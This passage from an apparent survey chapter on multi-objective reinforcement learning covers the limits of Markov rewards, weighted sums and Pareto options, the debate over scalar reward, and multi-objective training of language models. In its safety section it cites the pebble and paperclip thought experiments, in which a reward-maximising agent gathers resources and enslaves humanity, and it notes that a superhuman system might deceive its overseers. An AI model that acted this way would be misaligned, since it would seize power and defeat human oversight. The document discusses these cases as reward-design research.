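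Another solution is to use two rewards. If we ignore discounting, reward 1 could give 1 point for using format 1 in the first department and take away 1 point for using it in the second. Reward 2 would do the opposite. If the clinic accepts only policies that score at least 0 on both, it accepts exactly those that use the same format twice. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some list of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that never choose at random. If random policies were allowed, the clinic could accept one that never uses the same format twice, because an agent that switched from format 1 to format 2 half the time and from 2 to 1 the other half would also average 0 on both rewards.

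Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finite environments that finds a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. They tested it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Inexpressible goals therefore also arise outside specially constructed cases, although a random set of policies may not resemble anything people want.

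### Several rewards and one ranking

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider rules that rank all policies using the expected total of each of several Markov rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does.

This excludes lexicographic orders, rules that maximise the lowest total, and rules that maximise one total while keeping another above a threshold, except where the rule is trivial. For example, if every policy meets the threshold, the clinic only needs to maximise the other reward.

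The result depends on what it means for a reward to express a goal. A suitable Markov reward always exists if the designer only needs one particular policy to be the best, and that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate use the stricter definition, under which the reward must rank every pair of policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. That is a good reason to require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly, but the designer only needs this for the policies that training is likely to produce.

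Their second result concerns risk. An ordinary agent prefers a 50% chance of 11 points to a certain 5, because the gamble averages 5.5. If the designer could replace each total with its square root, the agent would prefer the certain 5, which would be worth 2.24, while the gamble would average 1.66. But when the discount factor is at least 0.5, the totals of two Markov rewards that rank every sequence of states and actions in the same order can differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant, so no Markov reward can make the square-root adjustment for all sequences. The adjustment may be possible in a particular environment where many sequences can't occur, but the designer would need to know that environment in detail.

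The third result covers goals about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to restore the old system". The clinic's designer could list every state from which the agent can restore it and penalise all the others, but this list would be wrong for a clinic with different software. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can express such a goal in any one known environment, but that no single reward can express it in every environment unless the goal doesn't depend on the environment.

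The results in this section and the axioms restrict different things:

| Goal | One utility function over histories | One Markov reward |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same format in both departments | Yes | Only if the state records the first format |
| Avoid gambles with the total reward | Yes | In general, only if the state records the total so far |
| Always be able to restore the old system | In a known environment | In a known environment |
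| Keep the chance of a leak at 1% or less | No (independence) | No |
| Put confidentiality before everything else | No (continuity) | No |
| Leave privacy and speed unranked | No (completeness) | No |

Reinforcement learning can still handle some goals in the "No" rows, because researchers have developed special algorithms for lexicographic and constrained problems.

### Options that no weighted sum selects

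As mentioned earlier, a weighted sum can make a balanced option impossible to choose. Suppose the clinic scores three agents from 0 to 10 on speed and confidentiality:

| Agent | Speed | Confidentiality | Weighted sum, with weight w on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 | 1 | 1 + 8w |
| Careful | 1 | 9 | 9 − 8w |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |

None of the agents dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. But the balanced agent never has the highest weighted sum, because one of the others always gets at least 5. A rule that maximises the lowest score picks the balanced agent, whose lowest score is 4, compared with 1 for the others.

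If we plot the agents with speed on one axis and confidentiality on the other, the straight line between the fast and the careful agent passes through (5, 5). The balanced agent lies below this line, in a dent in the frontier. If it scored 6 on both, it would lie above the line, and the weighted sum would select it for any w between 0.375 and 0.625. A convex set has no dents, because it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. When the attainable set isn't convex, it can contain Pareto-optimal options that no weighted sum selects.

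Whether this matters depends on whether the clinic cares about averages. If it used the fast agent for half its migrations and the careful one for the rest, it would average 5 on both, which is better than the balanced agent's 4. When policies can be randomised like this, the set of achievable averages has no dents. As explained earlier, the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex set, so their expected totals on several rewards do too. For these averages, every Pareto-optimal policy has the highest weighted sum, or ties for it, under some choice of weights.

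But a patient whose records leak gets no benefit from careful migrations elsewhere. If the clinic wants every migration to be reasonably fast and reasonably confidential, the average of 5 is misleading, and the clinic should choose the balanced agent.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nonlinear rules, such as those that favor balance between objectives, should apply to accumulated totals, not to the reward at each step. Suppose an agent alternates between earning one point for speed and one for confidentiality. A rule that counts only the lower of the two rewards would give it 0 at every step, even though it has 5 points on each after ten steps.

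### The dispute over scalar reward

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies to Silver and colleagues by arguing that intelligent agents usually have conflicting objectives. An animal needs food, water, safety and offspring, and a self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy use and the risk of harm. The paper adds that a weighted sum can't reach every useful trade-off and that no single number can represent a lexicographic order.

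Silver and colleagues argued that maximising a single reward is the general problem and that methods for several objectives are specialised. Vamplew and colleagues later argued the reverse, because a single reward is a list with one entry, so methods for lists of rewards also handle it. Both have a point, since a list can also be turned into a single number once someone supplies a utility function for it. Generality therefore doesn't decide which approach works better when nobody has that function.

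Vamplew and colleagues also cite biology. The brain may have something like a common currency for different rewards, but their relative values change. Food, for example, is worth more to a hungry animal. This is good evidence against fixed weights but weak evidence against a single utility function, because hunger can be part of the state the function evaluates.

Another defence of scalar reward is that an agent trained on one reward could develop several internal objectives by itself. For example, in evolution, selection for reproduction produced animals with separate drives such as hunger and thirst. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this could happen in AI systems, but think it is more practical to design the separate objectives directly.

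Their second main argument is that priorities can change. Suppose the clinic weights all five dimensions equally and records only the totals, and outcomes A and B both get 0.8. If the clinic later gives confidentiality 40% of the weight, A's total should fall to 0.6 and B's should stay at 0.8, but the clinic needs the separate scores to calculate this. An agent that learns from separate rewards can similarly prepare several policies for different priorities and switch between them without retraining. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that, when it detects that a person is displeased, apologises, updates its estimate of what the person wants and chooses another policy.

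The third argument concerns safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to navigate, understand tides, persuade people to help and even found a company. They present this as a way general intelligence could emerge. Vamplew and colleagues compare the example to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent system told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources.

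The danger in the pebble example comes mainly from what the reward leaves out. The results on incomplete proxies suggest that an agent rewarded separately for pebbles and shells would have just as little reason to spare anything else. A single reward that gave enough weight to human welfare would not have this problem. The example is therefore a much stronger argument against simple rewards than against scalar rewards in general.

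Separate objectives have a more convincing safety advantage when something unexpected happens. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory. A system with separate estimates for animal safety, human safety, product damage and production could detect that it has never faced this trade-off before, then ask a person or shut down. After an accident, investigators could also see which trade-off the system had made. These are arguments about design, not experimental results, and they acknowledge that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers.

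### Finding the number

Even if a single number that correctly expresses a goal exists, people may not be able to find it. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a squirrel, whose behaviour we could describe as maximising a single measure of survival. That description wouldn't help an engineer write a reward that made a robot behave like a squirrel.

If the clinic scores each of five dimensions in steps of 0.1, there are 11⁵ = 161,051 possible profiles. To find the utility of each one with von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, the clinic would have to state a break-even gamble for every profile, which is far too many questions to answer. A weighted sum needs only four answers, because the fifth weight follows from the others. This shortcut relies on the assumption that each dimension adds the same amount whatever happens on the others. If a leak makes a punctual migration worthless, that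 assumption is wrong, and answering the four questions more carefully won't correct it.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* warns that when several people have a say, one utility function for everyone could represent the average person and neglect minorities. Having people vote on a set of prepared policies instead takes longer and has the usual problems of voting systems.

The designer may also need to know where the agent will work. Abel and colleagues prove that a goal can be expressible by some Markov reward in each of two environments even though no single Markov reward expresses it in both. A reward that correctly expresses a goal in the clinic could therefore fail to express the same goal in a nearby hospital.

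### Training language models on several objectives

Developers who train language models face the same choice between one combined reward and several separate ones. If they add the separate rewards together with fixed weights, the problem is mathematically the same as using a single combined reward. Separate rewards can still help if each is easier to measure accurately, if developers want to change the weights later, or if the rule for combining them isn't a weighted sum.

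*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes examples of the first two. One group of researchers trained separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, then combined their scores in a weighted sum. Another group made the language model's behaviour depend on the chosen weights, so a user could change the balance between three qualities of a summary. A third trained a separate copy of a model for each objective and averaged the copies' parameters in proportions the user chose.

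Multi-objective methods become harder to use as the number of objectives grows. Most of the algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and most research considers two to four. One widely used psychological theory of human values includes ten values. At least one project, however, used 19 objectives for a language model, including honesty, verbosity and safety.

Song's (2026) survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes drawbacks both to combining objectives into a single reward and to keeping them separate. Training on a single reward tends to favour whichever part of it is easiest to improve, so a model may become more helpful but less harmless, or more complete but less concise. Keeping the objectives separate preserves performance across more criteria, but makes training slower and less stable. Song does not quantify this trade-off, so it is hard to tell from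 the survey when separate objectives are worth the slower, less stable training.

Separate rewards also don't guarantee that a developer can change one behaviour at a time. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), researchers looked for attention heads, small components of a language model, whose activity best distinguished good from bad responses on a given quality. They then suppressed the top 15% of heads for each quality, and compared this with suppressing the same number at random. These are the shares of Llama 3.1 8B's responses that showed each quality, as judged by another language model:

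| Quality | Unchanged model | Random heads suppressed | Heads for that quality suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 61% | 41% | 14% |
| Helpfulness | 85% | 77% | 34% |
| Coherence | 79% | 69% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 90% | 92% | 96% |

The heads clearly mattered for the first three qualities, but suppressing random heads also reduced honesty, so part of the fall in honesty came from general damage. Verbosity didn't seem to depend on a small group of heads.

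The heads for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped considerably, and suppressing the heads for any one quality also affected the other two. This suggests that training a model to be more harmless could also change how honest and helpful it is, even if each quality has its own reward. A developer who adjusts one reward should measure all three qualities again. Ma and colleagues didn't compare training with separate and combined rewards, so their results don't show which works better.
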